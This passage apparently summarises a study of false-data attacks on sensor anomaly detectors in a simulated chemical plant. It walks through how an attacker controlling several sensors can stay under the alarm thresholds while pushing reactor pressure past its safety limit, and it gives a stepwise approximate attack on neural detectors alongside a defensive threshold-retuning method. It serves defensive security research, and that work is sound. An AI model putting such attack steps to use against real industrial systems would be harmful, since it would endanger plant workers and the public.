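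The attacker knows all the detectors and thresholds and can alter up to B sensors. To make the controllers drive the plant into a dangerous state, the attacker tries to lower a critical reading x′_c as far as possible without an alarm:

minimise x′_c, subject to |x′ᵢ − gᵢ(x′)| ≤ τᵢ for every monitored sensor i,

where, as before, gᵢ is the predicted reading and τᵢ the threshold. Suppose that the detector predicts pressure as half of a flow reading plus a constant, with a threshold of 0.6. An attacker who controls only the pressure sensor can lower its reading by about 0.6. One who also controls the flow sensor can lower the flow reading by 2, which lowers the predicted pressure by 1, and can then lower the pressure reading by 1.6. The experiment put detectors only on the critical sensors, so a false flow reading would raise no alarm unless it upset another critical sensor's prediction.

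When the detectors are linear, standard optimisation software can solve this problem exactly. The result is then the true worst case for the detectors and limits in the model, which gradient attacks on neural networks cannot guarantee. For neural detectors, Ghafouri and colleagues used an approximate method:

1. Replace each detector with a linear approximation around the current readings.
2. Find the best small change to the readings.
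3. Check that change against the real detectors, and halve the step if it sets off an alarm.
4. Repeat from the new readings.

In one simulated attack, the reactor's pressure passed its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours, which could cause an explosion. The neural detectors predicted sensor readings more accurately than the linear ones but were generally easier to exploit, and averaging the two kinds did not solve the problem. The real gap in vulnerability could be larger, because the approximate method may miss the best attack on a neural detector.

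The defender's algorithm finds the critical sensor on which the best undetected attack does the most damage and slightly lowers its threshold. To keep the number of false alarms about the same, it raises the thresholds of the sensors on which the attack does the least damage. It then computes a new attack against the new thresholds and repeats the process until the damage stops falling. In the first round, it lowered the threshold for the stripper level and raised the one for the reactor temperature.

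Ghafouri and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the damage without increasing the total number of false alarms, but show the reduction only in charts. The gain from such an exchange is limited. Suppose five detectors with normally distributed errors equally share an allowance of one false alarm per hour, or one per 100 time steps in this simulation. Each threshold is then about 3.1 standard deviations. Giving the whole allowance to one detector would lower its threshold to about 2.6, a reduction of only 17%. Larger gains would require heavier-tailed errors or more false alarms, and one an hour is already a lot for a control room.

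The thresholds were tuned only for the linear detectors, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help the neural detectors, which were usually more vulnerable.
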